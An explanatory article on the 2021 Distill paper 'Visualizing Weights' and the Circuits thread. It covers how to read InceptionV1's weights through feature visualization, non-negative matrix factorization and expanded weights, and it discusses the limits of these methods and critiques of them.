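# "Visualizing Weights" (Voss et al., 2021): how to read the connections inside a neural network

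## Why the article studies weights, and what makes them hard to read

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units called neurons and numbers called weights, which set how strongly each neuron affects others. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task. The weights then stay fixed, and together with the network's layout they determine what it does with any input. *Visualizing Weights*, by Chelsea Voss, Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov, Ludwig Schubert, Ben Egan, Swee Kiat Lim and Chris Olah, explains how to display these weights and work out what they do. It appeared on 4 February 2021 in Distill, an online journal of machine-learning research.

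*Visualizing Weights* is the seventh article in Distill's Circuits thread, a series of short papers in which Olah and his collaborators, many of them at OpenAI, studied a single image classifier neuron by neuron. The classifier, InceptionV1, sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) opened the series with *Zoom In*, an essay making three claims they called speculative: networks contain meaningful features, the weights between features form "circuits" that people can study and understand, and similar features and circuits arise in different networks. The case studies that followed included *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), on neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. These papers relied on diagrams of weights but gave little explanation of how to make them, so *Visualizing Weights* explains the methods.

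Olah designed the original figures and wrote the text, starting from a document he had written to explain the group's techniques. Voss ported the article to Distill, upgraded the diagrams, edited some of the text and made a new figure showing how a neuron's influence can cancel out between layers. Cammarata, Goh, Schubert and Petrov contributed experiments and examples from their own investigations. Egan and Lim wrote one of the two accompanying code notebooks.

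### Neurons, layers and the weight array

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it runs the same feature detectors at every position of an image. Each detector is a neuron, also called a channel. The network computes its layers of neurons one after another. A neuron's activation is how strongly it fires at one position, so a layer's activations for an image form a three-dimensional array, with two axes for position and one for the channel.

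To compute one activation, the network takes a small window of the previous layer's block, multiplies every number in the window by a weight, and adds up the products together with a constant called the bias. For a single neuron at position (x, y), the sum is

z(x, y) = b + Σ W(Δx, Δy, i) · a(x + Δx, y + Δy, i)

where b is the bias, i runs over the channels of the previous layer, a is their activation, and Δx and Δy run over the window. A positive weight W makes the neuron fire more when the earlier neuron fires at that offset (excitation). A negative weight makes it fire less (inhibition). A non-linear function called ReLU then passes z unchanged if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative.

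The network reuses the same weights at every place in the image, so they depend only on the offset from the centre of the window and on the channels they connect. All the weights between two layers therefore fit in one array with four dimensions: relative x position, relative y position, input channel and output channel. A hypothetical layer with 5×5 windows, 200 input channels and 100 output channels would have 5 × 5 × 200 × 100 = 500,000 weights. Each neuron would use 5,000 of them, and each pair of one input and one output channel would have 25.

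These numbers would be far larger if the network didn't reuse weights. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a note published a month after the article, Olah estimated that reuse reduces them by a factor of 10,000 or more in the early layers of such networks. He counted about 1,000 distinct neurons in InceptionV1's early vision, few enough for a small group to study one by one, compared with about 150 million in V1, the corresponding region of the human brain.

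The 25 weights between a single pair of neurons form a grid small enough to read at a glance, and some grids have an obvious shape. In an example from Olah and colleagues, a neuron that detects small curves feeds a neuron in the next layer that detects larger curves at the same angle. The strong positive weights lie along an arc, and the weights around the arc are near zero or slightly negative. So the later neuron fires when small curves occur at each point along a larger one. If the earlier detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative.

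### Weights, activations and attributions

People who look inside networks display activations or attributions more often than weights. Suppose a weight of 2 connects one neuron to a later one at a given offset. That weight is the same for every image. If the earlier neuron has an activation of 3 there on one photograph, it adds 2 × 3 = 6 to the later neuron's sum. That 6 is the attribution, which is how much one neuron contributed to another on a given input, and it depends on both the weight and the photograph. If the earlier neuron doesn't fire there on a second photograph, its activation and the attribution are both 0, but the weight is still 2.

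Plain multiplication gives the right attribution here because the two layers are adjacent. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Curve Detectors* that a neuron's value before the ReLU is a linear function of the previous layer. Between layers that are further apart, other non-linearities intervene, so attribution becomes an approximation. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) multiplied each activation by the rate at which the output rises with it, but conceded that the field had no clearly right method.

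Activations, like attributions, are also limited because each picture covers only one input. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares this to looking at one tree at a time when you want a map of the forest. Weights don't have this limit, since they are the same for every input, but they carry less information about any particular case. A large weight from a neuron that almost never fires has almost no effect in practice, and you can't tell from the weight how often the neuron fires. For instance, one of InceptionV1's curve detectors fires in just 11% of cases across the ImageNet images that Cammarata and colleagues used.

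### The case for weights

*Visualizing Weights* compares understanding a neural network to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program that exists only as machine instructions. The weights correspond to the instructions, and the article calls them "the fundamental thing you want to understand". The comparison fits rather well because nobody ever wrote source code for these networks. As Olah (2023) observed in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, training goes directly from an objective to a finished set of parameters, with no readable stage in between.

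Olah defended the analogy more fully in June 2022, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. The number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so no one can learn what a network does by trying every input. A programmer reverse-engineering software has the same problem and solves it by reading the code, which is a finite description of what the program does in all cases. A network's weights are also a finite description. The largest language models may have hundreds of billions of them, and Olah expected the work to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program, but this is a different kind of difficulty from having exponentially many inputs to try.

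The article also draws a comparison with neuroscience, where researchers put great effort into mapping connectomes, the wiring diagrams of brains. According to the article, these maps showed, as of 2021, which neurons connect, but not whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. Researchers who work on artificial networks have all of this information from the start, and it seemed odd to Voss and her co-authors that so few of them studied it.

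There were exceptions. Researchers routinely printed the first layer's weights as small images, reasoned by hand about the weights of toy networks, and published summary statistics. To the authors' knowledge, the Circuits project as a whole, not this article alone, was the first to map weights between hidden layers (the layers between the input and the output) to meaningful algorithms.

### Weights need neurons

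Although the weights are "fundamental", Olah planned to start with the neurons. In slides for a 2020 tutorial, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, he wrote that reverse-engineering a network requires understanding the weights, but that "the weights can only be understood if we understand the neurons." His plan had two steps, which he described as not at all easy: understand all the neurons correctly, then understand the weights that connect them. By 2022 he was calling the search for understandable neurons, or other understandable units of a layer, arguably the central task.

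An example from his 2023 talk shows this dependence. A viewer can learn very little from a grid of weights between two unnamed neurons. The grid makes sense once the viewer knows that the input neuron detects a dog's head facing right and the output neuron detects a dog's head with its neck. A detected head excites the output neuron only on the side where a head belongs.

Olah compares a weight to a program statement such as y = x + 5, which means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. Yet x and y get their meaning from the statements that use them. Reading the weights and understanding the neurons therefore seem to depend on each other, so it is not obvious where to begin.

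There are two ways out of this circle. One is to start with the network's inputs, whose meaning is known because they are the red, green and blue values of pixels, and work inwards. The other is to study how neurons behave. Of the seven kinds of evidence about curve detectors in *Zoom In*, four don't use weights. They include the real images that make a neuron fire, artificial drawings, and the effect of rotating an image. A researcher can form a hypothesis about a neuron from such evidence and then use the weights as a separate test. Olah's 2020 remark therefore doesn't refute the article's thesis, but it changes what the thesis means in practice. Researchers still have to explain the weights in the end, but they spend most of their effort on other work.

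In the 2020 slides, Olah reported that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. Connections are harder to understand than neurons because reading a connection requires understanding the neurons at both ends. If people understand half the neurons in each of two adjacent layers, they understand both ends of only a quarter of the connections between them.

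### Curve detectors written by hand

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), published five days before the article, gave the best early evidence that people can read an algorithm from weights. It studied how InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors, then used the core ideas to build a replacement without any training. Olah wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in artificial curve detectors, and Cammarata expanded on it for the paper.

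They then presented synthetic curves to both networks, and the hand-written neurons responded approximately as the natural ones did across a range of radii and orientations. They also spliced the hand-written neurons into a model. Rebuilding neurons by hand is a much harder test than telling a plausible story about a diagram, because someone who had misread the weights would probably have built neurons that respond to something else.

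The hand-written curve detectors match the natural ones only approximately, and only in how they respond to shape. Natural curve detectors keep working when brightness, colour or texture changes, but the hand-written ones were not robust to colour and texture. The natural circuit also contains many smaller weights whose role Olah and colleagues said they did not understand, and the rough match in behaviour does not show what those weights contribute. Curve detectors are also a relatively easy case. They are only a few layers from the pixels, and the ten in the layer that the group studied most closely all use variants of one algorithm at different angles, so someone who understands one circuit already understands most of how the others work. In 2021 it was an open question whether the approach would work in later layers, where features are more abstract and this symmetry is less helpful.

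### Neurons with several meanings

The method also assumes that each neuron has one meaning, but many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. The standard example from InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Pictures optimized to activate it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no visible common theme. Olah and colleagues noted that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single connection stands for 25 connections that no one can consider separately.

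They traced such neurons to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. One layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, with weights for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that appear mainly to detect dogs. Because cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still tell them apart. This lets the network use fewer neurons, but it makes the weights harder to read.

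Four years later Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, called polysemantic neurons a roadblock for the original project and returned to the same network with sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that describe a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions chosen from a larger learned set. Gorton found curve detectors at orientations where no single neuron had responded. One neuron that fires for curves at two very different angles split mainly into two features that each respond to one of the curves and a third that responds to both. The third feature weakened when Gorton trained for greater sparsity. These results are examples from an early report rather than a systematic survey, but they show that a list of neurons missed some features even among the most closely studied neurons in the network.

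### Three obstacles

Voss and colleagues name three barriers that may explain why researchers so seldom inspected hidden weights, and they organize their methods around them.

First-layer weights connect to the colour channels of the input image, so anyone can view them as a picture. A weight between hidden layers connects one numbered channel to another, so its meaning is not evident. "Visualizing Weights" supplies the missing context, mainly by labelling each neuron with a feature visualization, which is an image optimized to activate that neuron.

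Neurons also interact indirectly, through one or more layers between them, so the connection that matters may not be in any single array of weights. For these cases, "Visualizing Weights" multiplies the weights of successive layers to get what it calls expanded weights. This method ignores or simplifies the non-linearities between those layers.

The number of weights also makes them hard to read. The hypothetical layer above has half a million weights, or 20,000 separate 5×5 grids, and a network has many layers, so someone has to choose which connections to look at. "Visualizing Weights" mostly selects the largest weights or compresses many weights into a few components. However, a later note on language models in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that helpful and harmful weights occur at every size.

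## Giving connections meaning with pictures and factors

### The basic weight diagram

To make the basic diagram in *Visualizing Weights*, a researcher starts with one output neuron they want to understand. They pick the input channels with the largest weights, assuming for now that these matter most, and draw the grid of weights for each one, with one colour for excitation and another for inhibition.

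The researcher then puts a feature visualization at each end of the connection. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the standard method for making one. The computer starts from random noise and works out how each pixel would have to change for the neuron to fire more strongly. It changes all the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats this many times. This process alone produces noisy pictures, so researchers add constraints that favour cleaner ones.

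*Visualizing Weights* compares these pictures to variable names. Someone who reverse-engineers a compiled program has to name the values in the machine's registers, or they soon lose track of them. Feature visualizations identify neurons in the same way, and a computer can make them automatically. Words are easier to print but lose detail. For example, InceptionV1 has several neurons for floppy ears, and labeling them all "floppy ear" would hide differences in how droopy and how long the ears are.

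The weight diagram adapts the semantic dictionary, a display from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. A semantic dictionary lists the neurons that fire at one position in one photograph, strongest first, with a picture of each. The weight diagram keeps the pictures and the ranking but uses weights instead of activations, so it describes a connection rather than a photograph.

### Families of neurons and pictures for each position

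A neuron has many inputs, so the article usually shows several grids side by side in the same format, an arrangement called small multiples. If two families of related neurons connect to each other, one family can label the rows of a larger grid and the other the columns. The article does this for curve detectors, and readers can see the pattern of weights rotate from one cell to the next.

These diagrams split the weights by input channel. The article also splits them by position. At each offset in the window, the output neuron has one weight for every input channel, and together these weights form a vector. Feature visualization works for any weighted combination of neurons, so the computer can look for an image that maximizes

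Σ W(Δx, Δy, i) · a(i)

where the offset (Δx, Δy) stays fixed, i runs over the input channels and a(i) is the activation of channel i. The result is one picture for each position, or 25 pictures for a 5×5 window. For a car-detecting neuron in InceptionV1, the upper pictures broadly show windows and the lower ones wheels. This method adapts the activation grid from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which makes the same kind of picture from the activations at each position of a photograph.

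The position display fits all the input channels into a small space, but shows only one picture per position. Suppose a position has large positive weights from a window detector and from an unrelated dog-snout detector. The optimized image may show only one of them, or a confusing mixture, and the viewer can't tell that either feature alone would excite the neuron. Voss et al. acknowledge that the method fails in such cases.

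### Factoring the weights

Many input channels often play almost the same role. One-sided non-negative matrix factorization (one-sided NMF) finds such groups and replaces the many channels with a few factors. The first step is to flatten the weights into a table W. Each row stands for one output neuron at one position in its window, and each column for one input channel. The method then looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to W:

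W ≈ S · C, with every entry of C at least zero

C is the channel factor. Each of its rows shows how much each input channel counts in one group. S is the spatial factor, which gives each group's positive or negative effect on each neuron at each position.

A standard way to find S and C is to choose the number of factors, fill C with random non-negative numbers, and then alternate between two steps. With C fixed, the computer finds the S that minimizes the squared difference between W and S · C. With S fixed, it adjusts C to reduce that difference, without letting any entry fall below zero. It stops when the difference no longer shrinks. Different random starts can lead to different answers.

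Here is an invented example with one output neuron, three positions and four input channels:

| Position | Fur | Gravel | Clear sky | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | −2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Two factors reproduce this table exactly. The first row of C is (1, 0.5, 0, 0), a group of rough textures, and the second is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), a group of smooth ones. The rows of S are (2, −2) for the left, (0, 0) for the centre and (−2, 2) for the right, so the neuron responds to rough texture on the left and smooth texture on the right. The weight from blur on the left, for example, is 2 × 0 + (−2) × 0.5 = −1.

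If C could contain negative numbers, a single factor, (1, 0.5, −1, −0.5), would be enough, but it would combine the presence of rough texture with the absence of smooth texture. Requiring C to be non-negative keeps the two groups in separate factors, and S records where each one excites or inhibits.

The method adapts the "neuron groups" of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which come from ordinary NMF on the activations for one photograph. Ordinary NMF makes both tables non-negative, which suits activations because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Weights can be negative, so in *Visualizing Weights* S can contain negative numbers too. The factors of the weights also don't depend on an image, so they don't have to be recomputed for each one as neuron groups do.

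The hypothetical layer with 500,000 weights gives a table of 2,500 rows and 200 columns. With two factors, S has 5,000 entries and C has 400. Together they have about 1% as many entries as the original table, though their product only approximates the weights.

With three factors, S holds three numbers for each position of each neuron. These can set the red, green and blue values of a pixel, so each neuron becomes a tiny colour image. *Visualizing Weights* presents this as a simple trick for readers who want a quick look at a network, and shows it for ten neurons in the layer mixed4d. The colours show spatial structure but not what the factors detect. Which factor becomes red is arbitrary, so colours from separate factorizations can be compared only after the factors are matched.

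### How high-low frequency detectors are built

The fullest example of factoring comes from *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, in which Ludwig Schubert, Chelsea Voss and their co-authors studied fifteen neurons in the layer mixed3a. They tested whether these neurons respond to a change from fine detail to smooth texture by generating images with a different frequency on each side, rotating them, and varying the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together the neurons covered all 360 degrees.

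The weights suggest that mixed3a creates the orientation by arranging unoriented detectors in space, rather than taking it from oriented detectors in the earlier layer. Most of the large weights into neuron 110 excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the opposite. The other detectors use the same two clusters of earlier neurons in different spatial arrangements.

Schubert then factored the weights from the layer conv2d2 to six of the detectors, using one-sided NMF with two factors. In the first factor, the five largest neuron coefficients are 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.55, and a feature visualization of the whole factor shows a generic high-frequency texture. In the second, the five largest are 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36 and 0.34, and the visualization shows a low-frequency texture. Each coefficient measures how much a neuron counts within its own factor. The larger coefficients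 in the first factor don't by themselves mean that it is stronger, because doubling a row of C and halving the matching column of S leaves the product unchanged.

NMF returns two factors whenever you request two, so the number of factors proves nothing. Voss et al. therefore tested what the factors respond to, using synthetic images that each contained a single frequency, shown at different rotations. Rotation had little effect on either factor. One responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, as their pictures had suggested. The test matters because it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a feature visualization.

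The spatial factor shows how the network builds each detector. The low-frequency factor excites the neuron on the side where it responds best to smooth texture and inhibits it on the other side. The high-frequency factor does the reverse, in a pattern that is almost a mirror image.

Some details don't fit as neatly. One contributing neuron, conv2d2 181, already detects a contrast between textures, so it has its own spatial structure. If detector 70 used that structure, the weights between them should form a positive stripe down the middle. Instead, the weights follow the high-frequency factor's pattern, perhaps with a slight positive bias. The "high-frequency" label is also incomplete, because the factor responds weakly to bright green and magenta.

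InceptionV1 has a bottleneck between the two layers that is similar in form to the factorization, which could have made the factors look cleaner. But Schubert found the same pair of factors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, including in networks without such a bottleneck. The bottleneck alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the result.

### Stripes in the last layer

Even without labels for the factors, the red, green and blue display showed Schubert that the weights in the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1 formed horizontal stripes in neuron after neuron. He thought he had found a bug. In *Weight Banding* (2021), Petrov, Voss and colleagues found the same stripes in ResNet50 and VGG19, but not in AlexNet. No individual weight was unusual, so someone inspecting them one at a time would probably have missed the pattern.

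A horizontal stripe means that a neuron's weights vary with vertical position but hardly at all with horizontal position. Petrov and his co-authors suspected that the stripes are caused by global average pooling, an operation at the end of many networks that replaces each channel with its average over the whole image. Averaging discards a feature's location, so the stripes might be a learned way to preserve some information about height before that happens. AlexNet has no such operation, and its final layers can treat each position differently.

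To test this idea, they trained a simplified network that reliably developed stripes:

- When they rotated all the training images by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical. The direction therefore comes from the images and not from a numerical fault.
- When they removed global average pooling, the stripes disappeared. The next layer then needed 49 times as many parameters, and the network overfitted its training images.
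- When they averaged only along the horizontal axis, the stripes left the last layer but appeared in the one before it, which surprised them.

Petrov and colleagues repeated the first two experiments on InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19. Rotation turned the stripes in all three networks. Removing the pooling eliminated the stripes in InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but not in VGG19. Pooling therefore seems to be a cause in most of these networks, but it can't be the whole explanation. They couldn't say whether the stripes help or hinder a network, and they offered no advice for designers.

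### Where factors mislead

Factors, like neurons, can be polysemantic. In a boundary detector, which responds to frequency changes in either direction, basic NMF puts high-to-low and low-to-high detectors into one factor. This factor summarizes the weights well but hides the difference between the two kinds of detector, which a reader needs to see.

Tracing a factor further back also requires returning to the individual neurons and checking when each one fires, because the network applies a ReLU to each neuron separately before the factor adds them together. Suppose two neurons have values of 1 and −1 before the ReLU and count equally in a factor. Adding those values would give 0, but the ReLU changes −1 to 0, so the factor receives 1.

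A third difficulty is that factoring one neuron at a time gives each neuron its own factors, which leaves researchers without a shared set for describing the whole layer. Factoring a family of neurons together, as with the six high-low frequency detectors, solves this only within that family. For a wider view of the network, *Visualizing Weights* recommends converting the factors back into neurons.

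### Can the pictures be trusted?

All the labelled displays depend on feature visualization. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, object that the pictures can be hard to interpret, so labelling weights with them only moves the difficulty from the weights to the features.

Experiments with people show that the pictures carry information. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants images that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1 and asked which of two new photographs would also activate it. Participants were right 82% of the time when the examples were feature visualizations, compared with 50% for guessing. When the examples were real photographs, they were right 92% of the time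 and answered faster. Photographs may have had an advantage because the participants were judging other photographs, but photographs are also the inputs that people usually want to understand.

Supporters of feature visualization reply that photographs contain things that merely occur together, such as a dog's eyes and the rest of its face, whereas an optimized image should contain only what makes the neuron fire. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski et al., 2021) tested this claim by covering part of a photograph with a square patch in one of two places and asking participants which version would activate the neuron more. Participants scored 60% with no examples and about 67% with either feature visualizations or photographs, so the visualizations did not show the claimed advantage in separating causes from coincidences.

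In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raised a more serious doubt. They first showed that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualizations show almost anything. They added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from images being optimized, and used it to switch between two circuits. Neurons still responded normally to photographs, but their feature visualizations could show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

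Another of their tests is more relevant here, because nobody had tampered with the networks in the Circuits thread. For each output class of an ordinary InceptionV1, they compared the activations caused by its feature visualization with those caused by photographs of the class. In the first two thirds of the layers, these activations differed about as much as those for photographs of different classes. They became more similar only in the last third. The network therefore arrives at the right output for the visualizations largely through different processing than it uses for photographs. This is strong evidence against using a class visualization to explain how the network processes a real image. It is weaker evidence against the labels in most of the diagrams above, which belong to neurons only a few layers from the pixels.

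Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for neural networks in general, even knowing exactly which images activate a neuron most and least, and how strongly, can't guarantee a better prediction for a new image than guessing halfway between those two activations. For example, two neurons could share the same most and least activating images, yet one could fire almost at full strength for dogs while the other barely fires for them. Pictures of these extremes would be identical for both neurons, so no one could use them to tell the neurons apart. The proof concerns the worst case and doesn't show that real neurons usually differ in this way. But it means that a picture alone can't confirm a hypothesis about a neuron, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend using pictures to explore.

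Newer methods make the pictures easier to recognize. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in intermediate layers have a distribution similar to that of real reference images. When a ResNet50 classified feature visualizations of its own classes, it recognized 99.9% of those made with VITAL, but only 21% of those made with the standard 2017 technique. Participants in a 58-person study also found VITAL's images easier to understand. However, the method can make it harder to identify what causes a neuron to activate, because some of what appears in the picture may come from the reference images instead.

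Optimized images can also go far beyond anything natural. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports an image optimized for a brain model's version of the fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces. It activated the modelled area about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face. Choosing real photographs doesn't remove all bias either. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that a cutoff for "strongly activating" images tends to admit many that barely pass it, and a small change in the cutoff can change the apparent meaning of a feature. They propose sampling images with probability

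q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

where p(x) is how likely image x is among natural images, s(x) is the feature's activation and β sets how strongly to favour high activations. At β = 0 the samples are ordinary natural images, and as β rises they activate the feature more. In practice the method needs an image generator to stand in for p, and Görgün and colleagues warn that generators can introduce artifacts of their own.

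The Circuits researchers reply to this objection that a picture gives a neuron a memorable name in place of an arbitrary channel number, and they never claimed that it captures everything the neuron does. Olah and colleagues treated feature visualization as only one of their seven kinds of evidence about curve detectors. The reply is convincing for neurons on which researchers also ran the other tests, such as the high-low frequency detectors, because there the label summarizes what they already know. By the group's own account, though, it studied many neurons in the early layers for only a few minutes. The label for such a neuron is closer to a first guess, and a wrong guess would lead a reader to misinterpret every weight connected to that neuron.

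## Following connections through intermediate layers

*Visualizing Weights* uses expanded weights to measure how an early neuron affects a later one through the layers between them. The method multiplies the weights along each route between the two neurons, then adds the products. If neuron A has weights of 2 to B and −1 to C, and B and C have weights of 3 and 4 to D, the expanded weight from A to D is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 4 = 2.

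Expanded weights have the same form as ordinary convolutional weights, with one small grid for each pair of neurons. Researchers can therefore label and factor them in the same ways.

### Jumping over bottlenecks

One important use of expanded weights is to skip bottleneck layers, which reduce the computation needed for large convolutions. InceptionV1 first applies a 1×1 convolution, which operates on one position at a time and reduces the number of channels, and then applies the larger convolution to the result. The hypothetical 5×5 layer with 200 input and 100 output channels needs 500,000 weights. With a bottleneck of 20 channels, it needs 200 × 20 = 4,000 weights for the first step and 5 × 5 × 20 × 100 = 50,000 for the second.

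Because so much information has to pass through so few channels, the neurons in a bottleneck are often polysemantic, and labelling them with pictures helps little. It is usually easier to understand how the wider layer before the bottleneck connects to the layer after it:

E(Δx, Δy, i, j) = Σₖ U(i, k) · V(Δx, Δy, k, j)

U(i, k) is the weight from input channel i to bottleneck channel k, and V is the weight from k to output channel j at the offset (Δx, Δy). The sum runs over the 20 bottleneck channels. InceptionV1 applies a ReLU after the bottleneck, which this formula leaves out.

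Schubert factored expanded weights of this kind for the high-low frequency detectors. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* also expands them one layer further back, to conv2d1, and again finds one factor for high frequencies and one for low frequencies. When both convolutions cover several positions, the sum also includes every pair of offsets that add up to (Δx, Δy), so the grids grow. For example, a 3×3 convolution followed by a 5×5 one gives a 7×7 grid.

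Some neurons in InceptionV1 instead come after max-pooling, which keeps only a channel's largest activation within a small window. A 1×1 convolution follows, so each of these neurons has just one weight per input channel. The Circuits researchers draw that weight at every position in the pooling window. This shows where an input could affect the neuron, but overstates the combined effect of several inputs. If a channel has a weight of 1 and an activation of 4 at three positions in the window, the channel contributes 4 to the neuron, whereas applying the weight at each position and adding the results would give 12.

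### Computing expanded weights with gradients

Researchers usually compute expanded weights as a gradient instead of multiplying the arrays themselves. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes as each input changes. For example, the gradient of z = 2a + 3b is (2, 3), the same as its weights. For several linear layers in a row, the chain rule of calculus multiplies the weights along each route and adds up the routes, which gives the expanded weights. Machine-learning software computes gradients automatically because training depends on them.

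The real network isn't linear, so the first step is to remove its non-linear operations or replace them with the closest linear ones. ProGamerGov (2020), a contributor to the PyTorch interpretability library Captum, added code that replaces each ReLU with a layer that returns its input unchanged and each max-pooling operation with average-pooling. Averaging over a 3×3 window gives each position a weight of one ninth, which produces the same flat pattern as the Circuits diagrams but with smaller values.

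The researcher then picks an output neuron at the centre of its layer and computes the gradient of its value with respect to every activation in the earlier layer. Cropping the empty border leaves one grid for each input channel. The altered network is linear, so the gradient is the same for every image. The method also suits unfamiliar models, because the researcher doesn't need to know where the software stores the weights.

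### What the product means

Since the researcher has altered the network, it isn't obvious what expanded weights mean for the original one. Consider two layers of weights with a ReLU between them:

y = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x)

The ReLU passes on small changes in a neuron that is firing and blocks them in a neuron that isn't. The true gradient is therefore

W₂ · D(x) · W₁

where D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each middle neuron that fires on input x and a 0 for each one that doesn't. If there were no ReLU, the product W₂W₁ would be exact. With the ReLU, it is the gradient for an input that makes every middle neuron fire, and there may be no such input.

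*High-Low Frequency Detectors* acknowledges that removing the non-linearities is "not a great approximation" of the model's behaviour. It uses the product to show how the neurons in the middle layer, if they had fired, would have affected the later ones. In that case, every diagonal entry of D is 1.

Expanded weights can also describe the average gradient over many images. If every middle neuron fires on the same fraction p of the images, the average of D(x) is p times the identity matrix, and the average gradient is p · W₂W₁. The expanded weights then have the correct relative sizes, but are all too large by a factor of 1/p. This holds even if the neurons don't fire independently.

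Unequal firing rates can change the pattern or even reverse a sign. Suppose the weights along one route between two neurons multiply to 2 and those along another multiply to −3, so the expanded weight is −1. If the middle neuron on the positive route fires on 50% of images and the one on the negative route fires on 10%, the average gradient is 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.7. The early neuron therefore excites the later one on average, even though the expanded weight indicates inhibition.

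With two middle layers, a route is open only when its neurons in both layers fire. The average gradient stays proportional to the product of the weights only if the neurons in the two layers also fire independently, which is unlikely because one layer drives the other. A neuron tends to fire when the neurons that excite it fire, and to stay silent when the neurons that inhibit it fire. Expanded weights therefore tend to underweight routes whose middle link is excitatory relative to those whose middle link is inhibitory.

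### A detector for the absence of colour

Expanded weights can help explain the neuron mixed3b 208, which detects black and white at the centre of its window. Its five strongest inputs from the previous layer, mixed3a, distinguish black and white from colour. These connections make sense, but they explain one black-and-white detector only in terms of others.

*Visualizing Weights* then expands the weights one layer further back and displays the eighteen largest, which come from neurons in conv2d2. Together they show that mixed3b 208 detects an absence of colour in the centre. The black-and-white detectors in the intermediate layer excite mixed3b 208, and colour detectors inhibit them, so a colour in the centre indirectly inhibits mixed3b 208.

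The method is relatively safe if the main routes from a colour detector all have the same sign. Suppose two routes have products of −2 and −3, which gives an expanded weight of −5. The true gradient is −5, −3, −2 or 0, depending on which middle neurons fire. It can be closer to zero than the expanded weight, but it can't be positive.

Expanding weights through more layers often produces smooth spatial patterns that look like diagrams of electron orbitals. *Visualizing Weights* shows these patterns for the connections from conv2d1 to mixed3b 268 and describes their smoothness as typical but unexplained. The method may create some of the smoothness, since replacing max-pooling with averaging spreads each weight over neighbouring positions.

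### When opposite effects cancel

Expanded weights are very misleading for mixed3b 345, a neuron that detects vertical boundaries between objects. High-low frequency detectors excite it whether the fine detail is on the left or the right. Neurons two layers back, such as conv2d2 89, strongly influence these detectors, but their expanded weights to mixed3b 345 are close to zero, which wrongly suggests that they hardly matter to it.

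A small invented network shows why. Let a and b be the amounts of high-frequency content on the left and right:

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

The expanded weight from a to y is 1 − 1 = 0, and the expanded weight from b is −1 + 1 = 0. The real network behaves differently:

| a | b | ReLU(a − b) | ReLU(b − a) | y | Gradient with respect to (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | (1, −1) |
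| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | (−1, 1) |

When the left side has more detail, adding detail there strengthens the boundary and adding it on the right weakens it. When the right side has more detail, the effects reverse. The two middle neurons never fire together, so the expanded weights describe a state that can't occur in this network.

If both kinds of boundary are equally common, the average gradient is also (0, 0). The expanded weights are then correct as an average, but only because two strong, opposite effects cancel out. If 70% of boundaries have more detail on the left, the average becomes 0.7 × (1, −1) + 0.3 × (−1, 1) = (0.4, −0.4). This makes y appear to respond more to detail on the left, even though it responds the same way to detail on either side. Measuring how often neurons fire therefore doesn't solve the problem.

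### Recovering the separate cases

*Visualizing Weights* briefly suggests three remedies and leaves the details to a future article. One is to find the largest gradient that any input can produce between two neurons. In the example, this is 1 for a, when a is greater than b, and 1 for b, when b is greater than a. The result correctly shows that detail on either side can excite the boundary detector. It doesn't show that these are separate cases, or that the same detail can also inhibit the detector. The maximum may also be hard to find in a large network, because many combinations of firing neurons never occur.

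Another remedy is to compute the gradient for one input. At a = 3 and b = 1 it is (1, −1), which correctly describes how the network responds to small changes around that input. But the gradient, like an attribution, depends on the chosen input, and someone who looked only at this one would think the neuron detects detail on the left.

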